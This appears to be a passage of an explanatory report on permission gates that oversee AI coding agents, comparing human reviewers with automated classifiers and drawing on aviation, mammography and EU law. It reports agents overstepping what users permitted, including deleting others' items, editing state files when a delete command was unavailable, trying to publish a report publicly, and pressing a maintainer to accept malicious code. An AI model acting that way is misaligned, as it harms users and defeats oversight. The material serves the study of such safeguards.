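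A safety gate with the same check would flag every action when an agent started an unfamiliar kind of task. If it escalated them all, two reviewers who can complete 24 cases an hour could soon fall behind. With the costs in the earlier example, the gate would instead block every action, because a 50 per cent chance of harm is above the upper threshold of 4.1 per cent, and the agent could do no work.

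## Do people or automated gates catch more dangerous actions?

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, an automated gate caught 89 per cent of dangerous commands and human reviewers caught 14 per cent. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and the reviewers were busy with other work. The same gate let most harmful actions through in an independent test where the harm depended on what the user had meant. People do much better in some other settings, such as cancer screening.

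### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the verdicts of Claude Code's auto mode classifier on the same commands.

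The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89.0 per cent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
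| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. Adding these reviewers to the gate therefore raises the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points. That gain would require someone to answer a prompt for every action the classifier allows.

In general, if the gate catches a share G of harmful actions, and the reviewer catches a share h of those that the gate misses, then

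combined catch rate = G + (1 − G) × h.

A reviewer's overall catch rate can be a poor guide to h. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937), but only 5 per cent of those it missed (6 of 116). If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and the combined catch rate would have been 90.5 per cent. Assuming that the 1,053 results are independent of one another, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. The evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same command. Some dangerous commands probably resemble ordinary ones, so both people and software miss them.

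A better reviewer could add much more. Someone who caught half of the classifier's misses would raise the combined rate to 94.5 per cent.

Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in the experiment. This matters because a reviewer who refuses everything also catches every dangerous action. Anthropic's earlier evaluation suggests that the classifier did not get its result by refusing too much, since it blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. However, that evaluation tested an earlier version of the classifier on different work.

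### How much is due to habituation?

Habituation means responding less to something the more it recurs. The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed the same. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline may reflect who was still being tested by then rather than a drop in attention.

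Repetition within a session also can't explain why the testers missed about 83 per cent of dangerous commands near the start. Their catch rate was already below the 20 per cent floor in Turan's fatigue model. They may have been in the habit of approving prompts before the test, or failed to understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The experiment does not separate these explanations, which call for different remedies. Fewer prompts would help with fatigue, for example, but not with a command that the reviewer doesn't understand.

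Data from ordinary use fit the first explanation. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But many users also choose to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

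The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests. A user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39 per cent is not a catch rate. Still, it shows that people don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them. A plan comes at a natural pause and describes the whole task, while a permission prompt interrupts the work and covers one step.

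People who review finished code also seem to pay attention. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a study of code changes that AI agents submitted to projects on GitHub, found that reviewers took longer over changes that affected security, asked more questions and applied stricter standards before accepting them. These signs of effort don't show how many faults the reviewers missed. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent used fake online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

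### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how serious the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher under manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

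Real sessions avoid the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose the mode themselves, and some, like the Gusto engineer in Vorwerck's article, choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if their reviewers are just as good as the classifier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurs across all sessions.

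Both comparisons come from Anthropic, which makes the gate. The experiment compared the gate with people who were clicking through prompts in the middle of a task. This fairly represents how many users behave, but it is a weak standard for human review in general. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The experiment does not contradict this advice, because it did not test how well an engineer checks a single important change with care.

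Anthropic's earlier evaluation included 52 cases closer to that situation, all real actions in which an agent had overstepped what an employee wanted. Employees had refused some of these actions, and someone had flagged the others afterwards. The classifier missed 17 per cent, or about 9 actions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Employees had therefore stopped at least some dangerous actions in their own work, but Anthropic doesn't say whether these included any that the classifier missed.

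In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

### Why an independent test found far more misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) focused on this problem of consent in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April 2026, they ran auto mode on 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they seemed to cover, and whether they concerned a test system or a live one. A typical request was to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", in a system that also contained similarly named jobs the agent was supposed to leave alone. For each request, a fixed answer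 key listed the items the agent was allowed to change.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the permitted set. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81.0 per cent. But these include edits to files in the project folder, which skip the classifier:

| | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
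| File edits | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Anthropic exempts these edits because a developer can normally review and reverse them later. But in the test, some of the files recorded the state of the system, such as which stored objects existed. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it often edited the file instead, which had the same effect. The agent was not trying to evade the gate, but such edits made up 49 of the 78 harmful actions that got through in the file removal tasks.

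Even excluding the file edits, the miss rate was about four times the 17 per cent that Anthropic had measured. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of work and do not regard the two results as contradictory. Their requests deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side, so a harmful command could differ from a harmless one by only a few letters in a name. The classifier also doesn't see the results of earlier commands, which might have shown that a job belonged to someone else.

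The agent completed 32.8 per cent of tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 29.7 per cent with no permission checks. The classifier was stricter with live systems than with test systems, but this mostly affected harmless actions. Its false alarm rate rose from 9.2 to 34.8 per cent, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1 to 74.7 per cent.

No human reviewers took part, so the study can't show whether people would have done better. A user who remembered which jobs were theirs would have had an advantage over the classifier, but only if they read the job's name before approving the prompt.

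### Telling the gate what the user meant

A second study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much of the problem lay in the requests. It repeated the 128 tasks in November 2026 with newer versions of the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of the forbidden actions that each gate examined, Claude Code's missed 54 per cent, Qwen Code's 80 per cent and Codex's 93 per cent. Two of the gates blocked a larger share of permitted actions than of forbidden ones, although none of the differences was statistically significant. On these tasks, there was little sign that the gates could distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones.

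Yang and colleagues then looked for the rule that made each action forbidden. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of the agent's earlier commands. For example, one request was to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. No reviewer, human or automated, could have worked out this restriction from the request alone.

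The researchers therefore added one statement to each request, such as that the agent could delete only files in the test area that belonged to a particular user and project. They then submitted the same recorded actions to the gates again:

| Gate | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False alarm rate, original request | False alarm rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
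| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, whereas making a gate stricter normally reduces misses but increases false alarms. Replacing the gate's model with a stronger one did not reduce both. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the gate's second stage, which the product treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, its false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

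When the agents repeated the full tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs, so there was nothing for the gates to catch.

Comparing catch rates leaves out part of the human role. The user knows whose files the request is about and can say so in the specification before the agent starts. In these tasks, doing so prevented errors that the gates mostly failed to catch. But the researchers derived their statements from the answer key, so the statements were always correct and complete. Real users would have to think of the right limits themselves, and Yang and colleagues did not test what happens if users leave one out. They also did not test the gates against an attacker.

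The study also shows that a gate built on a language model can judge the same action differently on different runs, which casts doubt on consistency as a supposed advantage of automated gates. Claude Code's gate judged the same 24 forbidden actions under the original requests three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

### Software that decides how many people should look

Breast cancer screening divides the work differently. Traditionally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The software therefore never cleared a patient by itself.

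The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the traditional one. About 90 per cent of scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That alone would mean an average of 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, or 45 per cent fewer, close to the measured 44 per cent reduction in workload.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) counted interval cancers to find out what each arrangement missed. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table combines interval cancer rates from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), detection rates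 from the expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and catch rates summarised by the medical reference service epocrates.

| | Software and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

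The trial mainly tested whether the new arrangement was worse than the old one by more than a set margin, and found that it was not. Interval cancers fell by 12 per cent, with roughly 82 cases under the new arrangement and 93 under the old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within the two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm. The position paper favours the first interpretation because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

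The radiologists did much better than Anthropic's testers. Fewer than 1 woman in 100 had cancer, yet two radiologists without AI caught about 74 per cent of the cancers that were eventually found. Rarity alone therefore does not make human review fail. Radiologists have years of training, and reading the scan is their whole task, whereas the testers were trying to finish a piece of coding and the prompts interrupted them.

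A pipeline for AI agents could copy the triage by having software decide how many people should examine an action. But MASAI's safety depended partly on at least one specialist reading every image, and automated gates exist largely because nobody wants to read thousands of routine commands. MASAI also introduced the triage and the marks on the images together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

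Another arrangement uses the software as an extra reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, so it could not influence these first readings. If the software's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This worked better than two radiologists alone. The radiologists and the software may still miss the same cancers, and the arrangement saves no work at the first reading.

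### When do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, of AI alone and of the two together. To compare such different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores.

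On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from a single study, two of which show the contrast:

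| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while those who are bad at it overrule good advice and accept bad advice. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

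Anthropic's testers were far less accurate than the classifier, so if this pattern held, combining them would reduce performance. But in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the review, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. If either the gate or the reviewer can block an action, adding the reviewer can't lower the catch rate, provided neither becomes less careful because of the other. Any harm would come from false alarms and lost time. The finding is therefore more relevant to pipelines where the reviewer can overturn the gate's blocks.

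Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, as Tan's framework does. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance. The review also covers no experiments after June 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so cases where AI is better alone are probably more common now.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) question whether these experiments gave people a fair chance. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they re-examined the 74 papers that reported the experiments. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with this feedback.

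Human-AI combinations tended to do better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), though the evidence for a difference was weak. The evidence was stronger when the AI explained its answers, where the estimate was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may make wrong advice more persuasive unless people can find out how often the AI is right. Berger and colleagues stress that these are correlations, because none of the studies compared participants who got feedback with participants who did not.

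Permission prompts give users little of this feedback. If a user refuses a command, it doesn't run, so they may never learn whether it would have caused harm. If they approve a dangerous one, they may find out only much later, when they notice something is missing.

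## Who should prevail when the person and the gate disagree?

A gate and a reviewer can disagree in two ways. Either the gate would block an action that the reviewer would allow, or the reverse. A precedence rule determines whether the action is allowed or blocked in each case. If the pipeline follows their shared decision whenever they agree, there are four possible rules.

### The four rules and their error rates

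| Gate's verdict | Person's verdict | Either may block | Both must block | Person may release what the gate blocks | Gate may overrule the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Allow | Block | Blocked | Runs | Blocked | Runs |
| Block | Allow | Blocked | Runs | Runs | Blocked |
| Block | Block | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

In the last two columns, one side's verdict is final, whether it allows or blocks an action. Real systems often give that side less power. A reviewer who can release blocked actions may never see the ones the gate allows. An action then stops only if both sides would block it, which is the "both must block" rule. Similarly, if a gate can veto a person's approvals but not their refusals, either side can stop an action, which is the "either may block" rule. "Human override" is therefore ambiguous until the designer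 specifies which verdicts the human can override.

Let G be the gate's catch rate and H the person's. If their errors are independent, the combined catch rates are:

either may block: 1 − (1 − G)(1 − H)

both must block: G × H

The same formulas give the combined false alarm rates when G and H stand for the two false alarm rates. Suppose the gate catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of harmless ones, while the person catches 60 per cent and wrongly blocks 2 per cent (invented figures):

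| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either may block | 96% | 6.9% |
| Both must block | 54% | 0.1% |
| Person's verdict is final | 60% | 2% |
| Gate's verdict is final | 90% | 5% |

The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how common harmful actions are. Compared with the gate alone, "either may block" raises the catch rate by 6 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 1.9. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong block, the rule is worthwhile when more than about 0.3 per cent of actions are harmful, leaving aside the reviewer's time. If the two mistakes are equally bad, more than 24 per cent of actions must be harmful for the rule to be worthwhile.

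Correlated errors change these results. Let x be the share of harmful actions that both sides would block. "Both must block" then catches x, and "either may block" catches G + H − x, so any change in x helps one rule and hurts the other by the same amount. In the example, x is 54 per cent if errors are independent, but it could be anywhere from 50 to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, the person catches nothing that the gate misses, so "either may block" catches only the gate's 90 per cent. At 50 per cent, the two never miss the same action, so "either may block" catches every harmful action.

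False alarms can overlap too. If the person wrongly blocks only actions that the gate also wrongly blocks, the false alarm rate under "both must block" is 2 per cent, 20 times what it would be if their errors were independent. Under "either may block", the overlap lowers the rate from 6.9 to 5 per cent.

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, and only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous ones were refused by both. If the testers had been able to release whatever the classifier blocked, the catch rate would have fallen from 89 to 13 per cent. The 13 per cent figure is probably too low, because the testers did not know the classifier's verdict, and a warning might have made them more careful.

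### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft. If a collision is close, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the advisories are coordinated so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Air traffic controllers also give crews such instructions, which can contradict the advisory.

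This happened on 1 July 2002 near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last 43 seconds:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller begins instructing the Tupolev to descend |
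| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and the Boeing's pilot complies |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory to climb, and the pilot in command answers that the controller "is guiding us down" |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
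| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on both aircraft died. The controller was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him by telephone. When he intervened, he gave the Tupolev's crew the wrong position for the other aircraft.

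The crews had no clear rule on whether air traffic control or TCAS took precedence. The Tupolev operator's manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, yet it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. Procedures from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that both pilots had followed their own countries' standard procedures. This is a generous reading for the Tupolev, given the manual's prohibition, but the documents did allow conflicting interpretations.

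The danger arose because one crew gave priority to TCAS and the other to the controller. Either instruction might have prevented the collision if both crews had given it priority. If both had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed near 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

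TCAS could reverse an advisory if a crew disobeyed it, but only under strict conditions, which kept frequent reversals from undermining pilots' trust. One condition was that the aircraft already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two aircraft were descending at almost the same altitude, so TCAS never reversed the advisory.

### The rule that followed

ICAO reviewed its procedures after the publication of an investigation report, dated 12 July 2002, on a near collision over Japan in January 2001. ICAO noted that in both this incident and the Überlingen collision, a crew had manoeuvred against TCAS when a controller's instruction contradicted it. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), the agency urged states in August 2002 to make clear that pilots must not manoeuvre against an advisory, even if a controller instructs them to, and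 it amended its procedures the following year. One reason was that a controller may not know about the advisory and may contradict it by accident. Another, according to FlightGlobal, is that the controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate than TCAS.

The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots in British airspace to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre until the crew has returned to its clearance.

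The amended ICAO procedure also ranks the automatic systems. Warnings of a stall, windshear (a sudden change in wind) or nearby ground take precedence over TCAS, which takes precedence over the controller. The procedure is as exact as a truth table, and it also specifies when each authority begins and ends. It ranks software above the controller but leaves the pilot to judge whether the exception applies.

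Following the rule means making some unnecessary manoeuvres. FOCA's *Resolution advisories* (2025), a notice from the Swiss aviation office, gives the example of an airliner that must break off its landing approach and climb because TCAS has detected an aerobatic aircraft below. The crew must obey even if the controller knows that the two aircraft will stay apart.

Pilots often fail to follow the rule. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski examined radar data from nine million flight hours and classified only 38 per cent of advisories as followed. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third incorrectly. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, reports in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* that pilots in the same study manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34 per cent of cases. A formal rule can give the gate precedence,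 but if a person has to carry out the gate's decision, that person's errors still affect the result.

The Airbus A380 has an autopilot mode that removes this dependence. According to IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, the aircraft can respond to an advisory by itself, although the pilot may choose to fly the manoeuvre manually.

### A gate that takes the controls

US fighter aircraft have a similar system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Earlier systems only gave a warning, so they could not help a pilot who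 was unconscious.

The engineers tried to design the software so that it would rarely overrule a pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was. As Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. This showed how late the software had to act to avoid annoying pilots. The software acts within the "nuisance budget", which is the time between that point and the last moment at which a full-strength pull-up would clear the ground.

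The design has three ranked priorities: do no harm, do not impede the pilot and, last, avoid a collision. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which accompanies an open-source version, explains that the software therefore does nothing if it can't verify the aircraft's orientation, because a mistaken manoeuvre could cause a crash. Claude Code, by contrast, blocks an action if its classifier fails to return a verdict. Both defaults make sense, since a mistaken pull-up can kill the pilot, whereas wrongly blocking a command usually causes only a delay.

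Pilots wanted final authority over their aircraft, and the test team at first let them override the automatic manoeuvre at any point, but changed its mind after flight tests. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes the engineer Mark Skoog as reporting that an override lasting 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of altitude. The team therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw controls during the manoeuvre but let the pilot pull up harder. The pilot can still deliberately disengage the system completely by pressing a paddle switch on the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force, but a slight movement of the stick is not enough.

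Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because it stopped counting earlier. In one case, a student lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, came round during the automatic pull-up and pulled harder. The FAA VAIL project reports that no F-16 had crashed in this way in the eight or more years since the system was installed.

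Counts of saves leave out unnecessary pull-ups, so they don't show how often the system raises false alarms. False alarms matter because pilots can switch the system off. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) warn that operators often ignore or disable safety systems that interfere too much. Their plan for certifying the technology in small civilian aircraft, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, also requires a manual disconnect in case the software activates by mistake and creates a danger.

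### What the Simplex architecture can prove

Auto GCAS is an example of a more general design called the Simplex architecture, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). *S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". The system is normally run by a complex controller, which may be too complicated to verify, like the controllers trained by reinforcement learning in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). A decision module watches the system and, if danger approaches, hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

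*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines when the decision module must switch to the simple controller. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. A set R of admissible states is recoverable if the simple controller keeps the system in R forever from any starting state in R. The module must switch before the system leaves R.

In an invented example, a cart is moving towards a wall at 4 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. But the decision module checks only every tenth of a second, and in that time the complex controller might accelerate the cart at up to 2 metres per second squared. The cart would travel 0.41 metres, reach 4.2 metres per second and need another 4.41 metres to stop. The module must therefore apply the brakes if the wall is less than 4.82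 metres away.

The proof of safety starts with the system in R. In each cycle, either the complex controller's action will keep it in R, or the simple controller takes over and keeps it there. The system therefore never leaves R, whatever the complex controller proposes.

This proof needs an accurate model of the system, a simple controller that keeps it in R, and a correct switching rule. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the decision module and the simple controller must run correctly in every cycle. If a fault in the operating system crashes either one, the guarantee fails. The design in *S3A* therefore puts both on separate hardware.

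Engineers also have to calculate R, which can be difficult. If their estimate is too large, the switch may come too late. If it is too small, the simple controller takes over unnecessarily and the system performs worse. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this calculation as the main constraint on safe switching rules.

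In Auto GCAS, the pilot replaces the complex controller. The proof assumes nothing about how well the pilot flies, so it covers an unconscious pilot as well as an expert. But it no longer applies once the pilot disengages the system. In general, a guarantee that still holds when a human can override the system has to assume something about when the human will do so.

A gate for an AI agent can use this design, with the agent as the complex controller and refusal as the simple one. Refusal is often a safe fallback because it leaves everything as it was. But suppose an agent replacing a server's access rules has deleted the old ones. If the gate blocks the command that installs the new ones, the server may be open to anyone. To prove that refusal is safe, a designer would have to show that the system is safe at every point where the gate might stop the agent.

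### How gates for AI agents settle disagreements

In Claude Code, whether the user or the gate prevails depends on the action. Sending code or passwords to an outside destination is among the "hard denies", which the user can't override within auto mode. To proceed, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

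By contrast, the user can lift a soft denial, and in manual mode the user's approval is final for any action the permission rules leave to them.

The hard denial resembles the fighter pilot's paddle switch because it stops a casual approval but not a determined person. But a pilot who disengages Auto GCAS gives up protection against one hazard, whereas a user who leaves auto mode gives up the classifier's checks on every later action until they switch back. If they forget, they could lose far more protection than the exception required.

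### Short deadlines and unforeseen cases

The case for letting the machine prevail is most convincing when time is short and the hazard is easy to specify. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds after the advisory and spent some of them discussing whom to obey. TCAS could measure the other aircraft's distance and altitude, which the crew couldn't judge by eye at night. BFU accepts that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but points out that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision" than TCAS provides.

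This argument is weaker for many AI agents. A command to delete files can usually wait a few minutes, and the user may know whose files they are when the gate does not. The user may also recognise a case that nobody considered when writing the specification. Suppose ransomware is spreading through a company's servers, and the quickest way to save its records is to copy them to an outside storage account. A hard denial would block the copy, even though copying may be the right decision.

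But an attacker who had taken over the engineer's account could make the same request with the same explanation. A rule that lets the engineer overrule the gate also lets the attacker do so, unless the gate has some other way to tell them apart.

Some invented figures show why this is hard to settle in advance. Take 100 disagreements in which the gate wants to block an action and the person wants to allow it. Releasing a harmful action costs 100, and blocking a useful one costs 50:

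| The gate is right in | Cost if the gate prevails | Cost if the person prevails |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cases of 100 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 20 cases of 100 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

The gate should prevail if it is right in more than a third of the disagreements. For familiar kinds of action, a designer can estimate this share from records of past cases. But the gate is most likely to be wrong in unforeseen cases, which those records don't include.

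Even if the designer knows that the gate is right 80 per cent of the time, letting it always prevail costs 1,000. Avoiding this cost requires identifying the 20 exceptions as they arise. If software could do so, the designer could add the test to the gate, and the disagreements would disappear. If the person has to identify them, the person prevails whenever they claim an exception, so giving the gate precedence has little effect.

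Requiring a deliberate override is a compromise that prevents reflexive approvals but not confident mistakes. The Tupolev's pilot in command heard the copilot point out the advisory and continued to descend.

If the action can wait, another compromise is for the gate to hold it at first and for a person to be able to release it after finding out more, perhaps with a colleague's agreement. A wrong block then causes only a delay. Two aircraft 36 seconds from a collision can't wait, so ICAO had to choose a rule beforehand and accept that it would sometimes be wrong.

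## What does the law ask of the human, and who answers when oversight fails?

Laws on AI oversight require a person's involvement to be "effective" or "meaningful", but mostly don't specify how to tell whether it is. They are rarely as exact as aviation rules, which specify when a controller stops being responsible for an aircraft and when that responsibility returns.

### What overseers must be able to do

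Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists some of these, such as systems for hiring and credit scoring. Others are part of products, such as lifts and medical devices, that the laws listed in Annex I regulate. A coding agent that tidies a repository would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 does not apply to most of the coding gates described so far.

*Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

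Article 14 also lists what the design must enable these people to do. Some items are much easier to test than others:

| The overseer must be able to | A test could establish | A test would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state" | Whether the button works, and how fast | Which states are safe |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Whether a refusal takes effect, and how long the reversibility window is | Whether the person will notice an output that needs overriding |
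| Understand the system's limits and watch for anomalies | How many known faults the person recognises | What score is good enough |
| Interpret outputs correctly | Whether the person reads sample outputs as experts do | Which reading is right when experts disagree |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine | Whether the person has had training | Whether awareness changes their decisions |

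An engineer can test whether a person is "able to stop" a system by pressing the stop button. "Effectively" refers to the result of oversight, and the Act sets no catch rate, time limit or maximum workload for judging that. Anthropic's testers were able to refuse every dangerous command, but they refused 14 per cent of them.

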